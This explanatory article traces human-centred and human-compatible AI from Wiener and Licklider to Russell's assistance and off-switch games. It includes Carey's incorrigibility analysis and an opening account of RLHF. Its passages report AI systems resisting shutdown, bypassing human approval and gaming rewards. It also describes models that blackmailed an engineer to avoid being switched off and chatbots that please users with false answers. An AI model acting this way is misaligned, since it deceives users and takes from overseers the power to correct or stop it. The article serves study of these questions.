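# Human-centred AI and human-compatible AI: how two research agendas diverged and where they meet

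## The two names and the older argument behind them, 1950 to 2013

Human-centred AI and human-compatible AI are two approaches to making artificial intelligence serve people. Human-centred AI covers research and policy that start from people's rights, needs and control over the tools they use. The European Union's "human-centric" is a related term. Human-compatible AI is research that tries to make very capable machines act on human preferences and accept correction. The phrase comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He led the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016 and later proposed three principles for machines that start out unsure of what people want.

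Human-compatible AI takes much of its vocabulary from computer science and economics. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Its objective is that goal as the designers wrote it down, usually as a quantity to maximise or minimise. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whether or not anyone has written it down. Because written objectives rarely capture all the preferences behind them, researchers speak of the problem of value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or value. Many researchers work on this problem because they fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

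Researchers in both agendas also use the term "human in the loop" for a person whose input, judgement or approval an AI system needs during training or use. The section *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook illustrates the idea with a car. The driver chooses the route and can brake to avoid an accident, but cannot adjust the anti-lock braking system in real time. As the car takes over more of the driving, the driver may be distracted or asleep when they need to brake.

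### One welfare office, two sets of questions

Suppose a welfare agency buys a system that scores each new benefit claim for the risk of error or fraud. Claims with low scores go straight to payment. The rest go to a caseworker, who can ask for documents, pay the claim or refuse it. The system learned its scoring from past investigations, and its objective is to minimise the money paid out wrongly.

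A researcher in human-centred AI would begin by asking whether the law allows the agency to score claimants using these data, and whether a person whose payment stops finds out that a score played a part and has anyone to appeal to. The caseworker may have the authority to overrule the score but lack the time to read the file, or have a manager who wants a reason for every departure. Claimants may have had no say in the design. Most of the answers depend on statutes, staffing and complaints procedures, which is why researchers in this field call their subject sociotechnical, meaning that they study the machine and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system.

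Human-compatible AI begins with the objective a system is given. If a system that handles benefit claims is scored on money saved, which is easy to count, and a withdrawn claim counts as a saving, it can do well by demanding so many documents that eligible people give up. The score leaves out the harm to families who wrongly go without. Rewriting the objective would fix this problem but probably leave others, since nobody can list in advance everything that matters. It therefore matters whether the system treats its objective as certain. If it does, a caseworker who overrules it is an obstacle to a better result, whereas a system that treats the objective as a fallible guide to what people want would take the same intervention as evidence that the objective is wrong.

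The last case in this line of thought is a far more capable system that can plan ahead and predict which caseworkers will object. It could improve its figures by sending doubtful cases to those who never object. The caseworkers would still have authority on paper, but in practice they would no longer correct the system.

A system with a well-chosen objective may still have no legal basis. An agency may also have an excellent appeals procedure but run a system with an error that no single appeal would reveal. The phrase "what people want" is hard to apply too, because ministers, taxpayers and claimants want different things from a welfare office.

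### Overlapping labels and neighbouring fields

In practice, people do not always distinguish between the two names. The textbook section includes the question of how designers can create "human-centred AI or human-compatible AI", as if the terms were interchangeable, and refers the reader to both Russell and Ben Shneiderman, the best-known advocate of human-centred AI, for answers. In *We're only human after all*, an article in AI & Society, Ryan (2024) counted 27 universities with human-centred AI laboratories and included Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI among the laboratories. The human-centred label is so broad that Ryan also found it at Microsoft, IBM and Google, and at the G7, the United Nations and the World Bank.

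Guest, in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025), goes further, arguing that all AI involves human cognition, whatever its makers call it. Guest sorts the relations between people and machines by their effect on human mental work, and considers displacement harmful, enhancement beneficial and replacement neutral. By that test, the welfare agency would have to find out how the scores affected its caseworkers' judgement, regardless of the label it chose.

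Most studies that try to measure the distance between the two agendas instead compare two larger fields, AI ethics and AI safety. Human-centred AI is closest to AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. Human-compatible AI is closest to AI safety, which tries to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control as systems grow more capable. Both matches are loose, because human-centred AI includes much work on usability that few people would call ethics, and AI safety includes work on security and testing that does not draw on theories of human preference. A survey or publication count that separates ethics from safety is therefore indirect evidence about human-centred and human-compatible AI.

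### Losing control and extending the mind, 1951 to 1962

Worry about control is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon surpass their makers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, but he proposed no remedy.

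In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people might not be able to step in and change a machine's course in time. He rejected the common belief that they always could because nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its own strategy by analysing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its designers no longer understood many of the steps by which it reached a move, and might work them out only after the game was over.

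Wiener then argued that correcting a machine requires both the power to switch it off and knowing in time that something is wrong. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. A factory owner who programs a plant for maximum output of bottles may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points but lose the country if the rules of the game leave out the country's interests. Wiener concluded that the users of a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

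Wiener's argument describes two faults, a wrong purpose and a late correction, and the disaster needs both. Prompt correction would repair a wrong purpose, and with the right purpose there would be little to correct. Researchers in human-compatible AI later concentrated on the purpose and on whether a machine would accept correction at all. The delay matters just as much to anyone who designs control rooms or sets caseload limits. People want a mechanical servant to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener doubted that it could be completely both.

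Two months before Wiener's paper appeared, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a more hopeful arrangement in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. As evidence, Licklider cited a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He conceded that one subject was an inadequate sample.

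Licklider distinguished this partnership from the "semi-automatic" systems of the day, in which engineers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left the remaining tasks to people. He wrote that the people in such systems were there more to help than to be helped. His paper is one of the founding papers of augmentation, the use of machines to extend what people can do instead of replacing them, but he expected the partnership to be temporary. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

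Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect working at a screen some three feet across, with a computer as a "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the clerk redraws it and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every decision about the building. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and methods of work, rather than the computer alone.

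### Human-centred systems and the debates of 1997

Engelbart had diplomats, executives, scientists and lawyers in mind. Mike Cooley came to the subject as a senior design engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer with some 18,000 workers at 17 plants, much of whose output was military. His 1981 *Acceptance speech* for the Right Livelihood Award described the workforce's response to the threat of closures. Their committee wrote to 180 outside experts to ask what else the plants might make, and got three useful replies. It then asked the workers, who produced 150 proposals, including a portable kidney machine, a heat pump and a vehicle that could run on both road and rail. Instead of doing a stress calculation for the road-rail vehicle's axle, the designers asked a skilled worker how thick it should be. He said 35 millimetres, and the axle held.

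Cooley used the story to illustrate tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot put into words. If skill is partly tacit, a system that captures only what workers can state will lose some of it, and designers who leave workers out will not notice the loss. Lucas declined to make the heat pump, although Cooley says a secret company forecast put the European market at £1 billion. He thought the company refused because accepting the plan would have meant admitting that the workforce could decide what to make and for whom. Cooley was a participant in the dispute, and the company would no doubt have explained its decision differently.

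The ideas in the plan outlasted the business proposal. Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley* credits Cooley with pioneering the concept of human-centred systems. *Architect or Bee?* (Gill, 2016), a tribute by a long-time collaborator, treats the 1976 plan as the foundation of a British human-centred movement and a catalyst for similar ones in Scandinavia and Germany. Gill and Cooley launched AI & Society in 1986 with the subtitle "Journal of human-centred systems", so the name "human-centred" was in use three decades before Berkeley had its centre. In the journal's first volume, *Human Centred Systems* (Cooley, 1987) warned that the loss of skill was spreading from the shop floor to intellectual work. It cites both Wiener's paper and Licklider's.

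Ten years later, the argument about control had extended to the personal computer. Shneiderman, then head of a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) set out the opening positions, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) included excerpts from the exchange.

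Maes argued for software agents, programs that track a user's habits and interests, adapt as these change, run continuously in the background and act without being asked. She reasoned that untrained users faced more information than they could handle, and that overloaded people delegate. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a record could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and keep the price high until near the end. Those instructions are an objective in the sense used in human-compatible AI, and a mistake in them would cost the owner a few dollars. Maes deliberately chose cases where mistakes would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing.

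Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his own term from 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, arranged by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on treatment. Odd lines on the chart looked like a software bug but turned out to be groups whom the police had arrested together in drug raids. He said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up. He also doubted that a computer could easily work out a user's intentions, and he feared that talk of intelligent agents would let designers and operators avoid responsibility for what the machine did.

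By the end they had moved closer. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it when they wished. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": adaptive methods could be useful below the surface, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. His later essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the debate as a starker contest between machine autonomy and human control than the transcript shows. The essay also objects to the phrase "human in the loop", which in his view often implies a grudging acceptance of human control. Licklider had made much the same complaint about semi-automatic systems.

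Human-centred AI grew out of Shneiderman's side of the debate, which he developed into a design framework from 2019. Human-compatible AI has elements of both sides. The machine it aims for resembles Maes's agent, which learns its user's preferences and acts on them, but Russell's insistence that the machine should remain uncertain about those preferences is closer to Shneiderman's doubts about such agents. In 1997 neither speaker had to consider an agent that might stop its user from bypassing it.

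### Superintelligence before 2014

A small group of writers was already considering that case, building on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and argued that designers would have to make such a machine friendly to people before it became powerful, since they might not get a second attempt. In 2004 he suggested that it should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Designers would then not have to write out a list of values, but they would still have to specify how the machine should work out what people would want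 and what it should do where their wishes would conflict.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote an early academic analysis of existential risks in 2002 and a year later published the thought experiment for which the field became known. In it, an agent far cleverer than people, whose only goal is to make paperclips, turns everything within reach into paperclips, including what people need to live. The *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* section calls this seemingly absurd and says the imagined machine lacks common sense. One objection is that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would probably not misunderstand its instructions so badly.

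Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that the machine need not misunderstand what people want. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The machine might know that nobody wanted so much harm done for the sake of paperclips, but that knowledge would give it no reason to stop. He added that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. An agent with a slightly wrong objective would then have a reason to resist correction. Wiener had not gone that far. His bottle factory worked too quickly for its owner but did nothing to stop him from closing it. Both of Bostrom's claims describe what an agent that consistently pursues a fixed goal would do, but they leave open how likely engineers are to build one.

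The post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, notes the strong overlap between Wiener's paper and the forum's discussions of AI risk. It also quotes the passage about the war game.

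## Building machines that are unsure what people want, from 2014

In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the argument that superintelligent machines could be dangerous. The same year a group led by the computer scientist Alan Fern published a model of a much simpler machine, a digital assistant that has to work out what its user is trying to do. Stuart Russell's programme at Berkeley combines the two, responding to the danger Bostrom described with an idea that appears in an early form in Fern's model, a machine that pursues a goal it cannot observe directly.

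### A centre at Berkeley

Russell was a critic from within mainstream AI research. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities use. Open Philanthropy (2016), an American grant-maker, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch a centre under his leadership, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) posted the news on 29 August. The grant-maker said Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Its staff thought a well-funded centre at a major university would establish such work as an ordinary part of AI research. They gave a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

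The founding team consisted of computer scientists from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and one psychologist, Tom Griffiths. Their list of possible topics included the inconsistency of human values, trade-offs between people, and words such as "health" and "death" that designers can only partly define. Russell said in a launch statement, published in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*, that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots should learn them by observing people. The centre's stated aim is to turn AI research "towards provably beneficial systems" (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). A proof that a system is beneficial would show that, under stated assumptions, people are no worse off with the machine than without it.

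### The case against fixed objectives

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea from Aristotle to the economics of the 1940s and notes that control engineers, statisticians and economists work the same way. The model has worked well wherever someone could write down the full objective, as in chess and Go programs.

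When a written objective leaves something out, a more capable machine does more damage. Interviewed for *AI could be a disaster for humanity* (Piper, 2019), Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone cancer so it can run millions of trials at once. Adding prohibitions would not solve the problem. People have been writing tax law for 6,000 years, he said, and multinational companies still find ways round it. In a smaller example from his textbook, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for each load of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

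Russell gathered the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. Its reviewers disagreed about the catastrophes it describes. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote a hostile review for Nature. In one of the book's stories, a machine suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans. Leslie saw no intelligence in such a machine, and he was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise argued in the New York Times that general intelligence could not exist without common sense and values.

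These critics and Russell use "intelligence" differently. Russell means success in reaching an objective, whatever it is. Leslie's complaint has force if intelligence also includes judgement about which objectives are worth reaching. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reply. On whether such machines will arrive, *If We Succeed* asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. In 2022 Russell did not think general-purpose AI was close. By 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he reported that almost all the heads of the companies trying to build it expected it between 2027 and 2030.

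In Russell's view the standard model went wrong by applying to machines a definition of intelligence that suits people. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, so machines should pursue ours. *Human Compatible* turns this into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
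3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of entire possible futures. He also uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, failures to act, and even the objects and institutions people have made.

Most of the novelty is in the second principle. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but they kept assuming that it knew its goal. Uncertainty about the goal affects what the machine should do only if it can get evidence about the goal while it is working, because it then has something to gain by watching, asking or waiting. Otherwise, it may as well pursue the average of all the objectives it thinks possible.

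Russell compared this proposal with a human-centred one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, his response to the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. The manifesto calls for people to shape technologies to human values and needs, instead of letting technologies shape humans. Russell thought social media showed the need for this. He argued that click-maximising algorithms learn to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. But he proposed to "do more than" the manifesto asks. Because people cannot necessarily put their values and needs into words, he wanted machines built to respond to those values, whatever they turn out to be.

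That moves part of the work from people to the machine. Under the manifesto, citizens, legislators and engineers would decide what a technology is for and would have to state and defend their reasons. Russell's machine would keep learning what people want after delivery, by observing their behaviour. This helps with wishes that nobody thought to mention, but people have not debated values they never put into words, or written them into law. Russell does not think machine design is enough. *If We Succeed* calls for a theory of "sociotechnical embedding", a counterpart to city planning that would judge AI systems by the real consequences of deploying them. He left that theory to others and worked on the problem of control.

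### The assistance game

The mathematical version of the three principles is older than the book. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from an existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what rewards would explain the behaviour. They saw two flaws in using this technique alone. First, a robot that adopted the rewards it inferred from watching people get coffee would want coffee for itself, so they made the robot's objective to maximise the person's reward. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but the quickest way to make coffee is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

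Their alternative, now called an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both see the state of the world, *s*, and each chooses an action. Both then receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for everything about the person's wishes that affects the score. The human knows θ. The robot knows the possible values of θ and starts with a prior, a probability for each of them. After each human action it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

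P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

A value of θ becomes more probable if a person with those wishes would have been likely to act that way. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in such a pair the robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not a memory of the whole history.

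In one of their examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and hers is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working only for herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that reads this as ordinary expert behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining possible values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her.

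If she makes one staple and one paperclip instead, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Because the two players share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn from her actions, so a programmer doesn't have to add either behaviour.

A machine cannot always learn what a person wants by watching her, however reliably she acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when every action that is best for her real goal is also best for some rival goal, a machine that only watches her pursue it can never be certain which goal she has. For example, someone who takes flour from a cupboard may be making bread or a cake. In the paper's solution, the person again chooses actions that reveal her goal, and the machine expects her to do so. The paper also sets out when a single round of this reasoning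 is enough to recover the best play of the full game.

### The off-switch game

Wiener had argued that an off switch is useless if the operator learns of the trouble too late. Russell's group studied a different problem, how a machine could have a reason to disable the switch. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so if someone turns it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human in which the robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Being off is worth 0 to both of them.

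Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes mistakes, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once, because she knows whether the action is good.

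If the person chooses wrongly with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10, or 6 − 10*p*. This is more than the 2 expected from acting at once only while *p* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by waiting, so it gains nothing by waiting and expects less if the person might be wrong. The table gives the value of each choice for three degrees of confidence.

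| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20% of the time | Wait, human errs 40% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

With these stakes, a robot that estimates its action is more likely good than bad should defer to a person only if that person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure should defer only to someone who makes the wrong choice less than once in a hundred times. The incentive to accept correction therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, which is dangerous only when that confidence is unjustified.

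The general theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* shows that, for any set of possible values, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For fallible humans, the paper assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. It gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool as an example of a person who should not have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the special assumptions and showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

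Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can make it more deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The game also assumes that consulting the person causes no loss. In the example above, a delay that reduced the value of the outcome by more than 4 would outweigh even faultless advice, so Wiener's slow operator remains a problem. The game also gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

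### Faulty models and private information

The theorem also assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the alternative is worth 1. The action is therefore slightly better when θ is 0 and disastrous, at −50, when θ is 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the action's value as 2 + 52θ.

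The faulty robot rates the action as better whatever θ is. It learns nothing useful from an order to do something else or shut down, because in its model no sensible person would give one. It treats the order as a mistake and carries on. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases averages 2.5 across all cases, more than the maximum gain of 2. Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown order, which made the game worth playing again, at an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot still took a route on which nobody had the chance to give the order, if one was available. Carey concluded that the Berkeley theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

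Russell's group had anticipated part of this problem. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and leaves faulty models to future work, and Russell says in later summaries that a robot's value to people depends on assumptions about its prior. A robot that gave some probability to errors in its own code would do better in Carey's example. Carey answers that no computer can reason over every possible world and value function, so real designers will use shortcuts, and each shortcut may leave out the error that matters. Carey would have engineers verify one small component that obeys shutdown orders, so that safety does not depend on the entire model of human wishes being right. An engineer could build such a component into a machine that is uncertain about human preferences, but Carey's example refutes the idea that this uncertainty guarantees obedience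 by itself.

A problem remains even when the model is correct and the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Russell and produced at his centre, lets each side know something the other does not. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

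| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should say no on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on the new one, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1. The pair do best if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, which it does half the time even though the user is rational. The expected payoff is then 7/4.

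The obvious remedies can make matters worse. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. But limited communication between them sometimes makes the assistant defer less, and so can giving the human more information or giving the assistant less information. In the file example, the user has no cause for complaint, because bypassing her serves her interests. But whoever supervises the assistant sees it acting without permission and may be unable to tell good judgement from a sign error.

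### Whether preferences are the right target

Carey and Garber accept that the machine should serve human preferences and ask whether it will. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute that goal. They argue, among other things, that people depart from rational choice in systematic ways, and that one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is pursuing her preferences imperfectly or reliably acting against them. Russell makes a similar point with chess, where a machine that assumed players were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

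Better psychology might solve that problem, but it would not supply a ranking when a person has none. Someone choosing between options that serve different values may think that neither is better and that they are not equal either. Preferences also change. Some changes come from learning, and an assistant could try to work out what a person would want if she knew more. Others come from a decision to live differently, or from adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and a machine that optimises for either may end up steering the person. Tan and colleagues think preferences are the product of values and reasons, and they see no justification for making preferences themselves the target.

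Instead, they would hold an AI system to standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They think a good general-purpose assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, an idea they take from the 2016 paper on assistance games. It helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and it may refuse to harm someone else. They accept that a numerical reward is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

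Russell had already conceded many of the difficulties. In *If We Succeed*, he asks whether a machine should help a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035, and how it should serve many people who want different things. He also warns that it might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell regards these as open research questions within the new model, while Tan and colleagues regard most of them as reasons to change the target. The disagreement depends on whether each person has a complete ranking of futures for a machine to discover. If so, better models of human error should bring machines closer to it. If not, θ describes nothing definite in many of the choices people care about most, and the assistance game is a useful approximation for bounded tasks.

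Of the two answers, theirs is also closer to human-centred AI. In the previous section's welfare agency, the standards for a claims assistant would come from the law and from negotiation among claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers. The assistant would still have to learn what each claimant needed, but it would not use anyone's behaviour to infer what a good decision is.

### Minecraft houses and deployed systems

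For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it possible to solve larger ones, including a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. The paper described value alignment in the real world as still far off.

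The biggest advance so far came from Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*. They built an assistant that helps a person construct a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

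A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from planning. Their neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses those estimates to plan. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, but noted that such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

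The training partner was a simulated person, based on recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. With this partner, the finished assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built about 3 per cent. In a study, real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections, because after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others itself.

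This experiment is good evidence that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals can be solved and that the result helps real people. It is weaker evidence against current training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, because RLHF does not fit the game easily. The experiment also does not address Tan's objections, since the player can see a complete plan that never changes.

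Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work but sketched how the method might apply to them. Chat messages would be the moves, and one language model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see. Another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. A programming assistant could also face tests hidden from the user, and would then benefit from finding bugs the user would never notice. Because simulated users would replace people during training, errors in the simulation could give the assistant a mistaken idea of what people want.

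No published account describes a widely used AI assistant that works this way. In *If We Succeed*, Russell predicted a swing away from relying on deep learning alone and back towards systems with explicit logic and probabilities, which would have suited a machine that keeps a list of possible human goals. But in his 2026 talk, according to the Hindustan Times, he said that around 2020 researchers had "started just imitating human beings" by training systems on what people write. He expects these systems to acquire the writers' aims of staying alive, growing rich and gaining power.

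This changes his account of the danger. *If We Succeed* traced the danger to objectives that people put into machines, whereas an imitator can pick up objectives that nobody chose. As evidence, Russell cited tests in which models read the email of the engineer who was due to switch them off, found something compromising and blackmailed him. In a recent interview for *TI pioneer*, on the Estonian public broadcaster's science site ERR Novaator, he added that training rewards chatbots for pleasing their users, even with false answers. He still recommends a machine that is never fully certain of its objective.

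## People as teachers and judges of AI models, from 2017

While Russell's group was solving small assistance games, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found a simpler way to teach a machine what people want. They showed people two examples of the machine's behaviour and asked which was better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is based on these comparisons, became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

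Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, began with tasks whose objective is hard to write down, such as having a robot scramble an egg. A person may also be unable to demonstrate such a task, for instance if the robot's body is very unlike a human's. But people can often recognise good behaviour. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. With at most five hours of these comparisons, a program that never saw the official score learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

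### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI applied the method to language in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The underlying model, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different skill from following an instruction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed its behaviour in three steps:

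1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

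People take no part in the last step, because it would cost far too much to have them read every answer. The reward model stands in for them, so a great deal depends on how it turns their choices into scores. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*ᴬ) / (exp(*r*ᴬ) + exp(*r*ᴮ))

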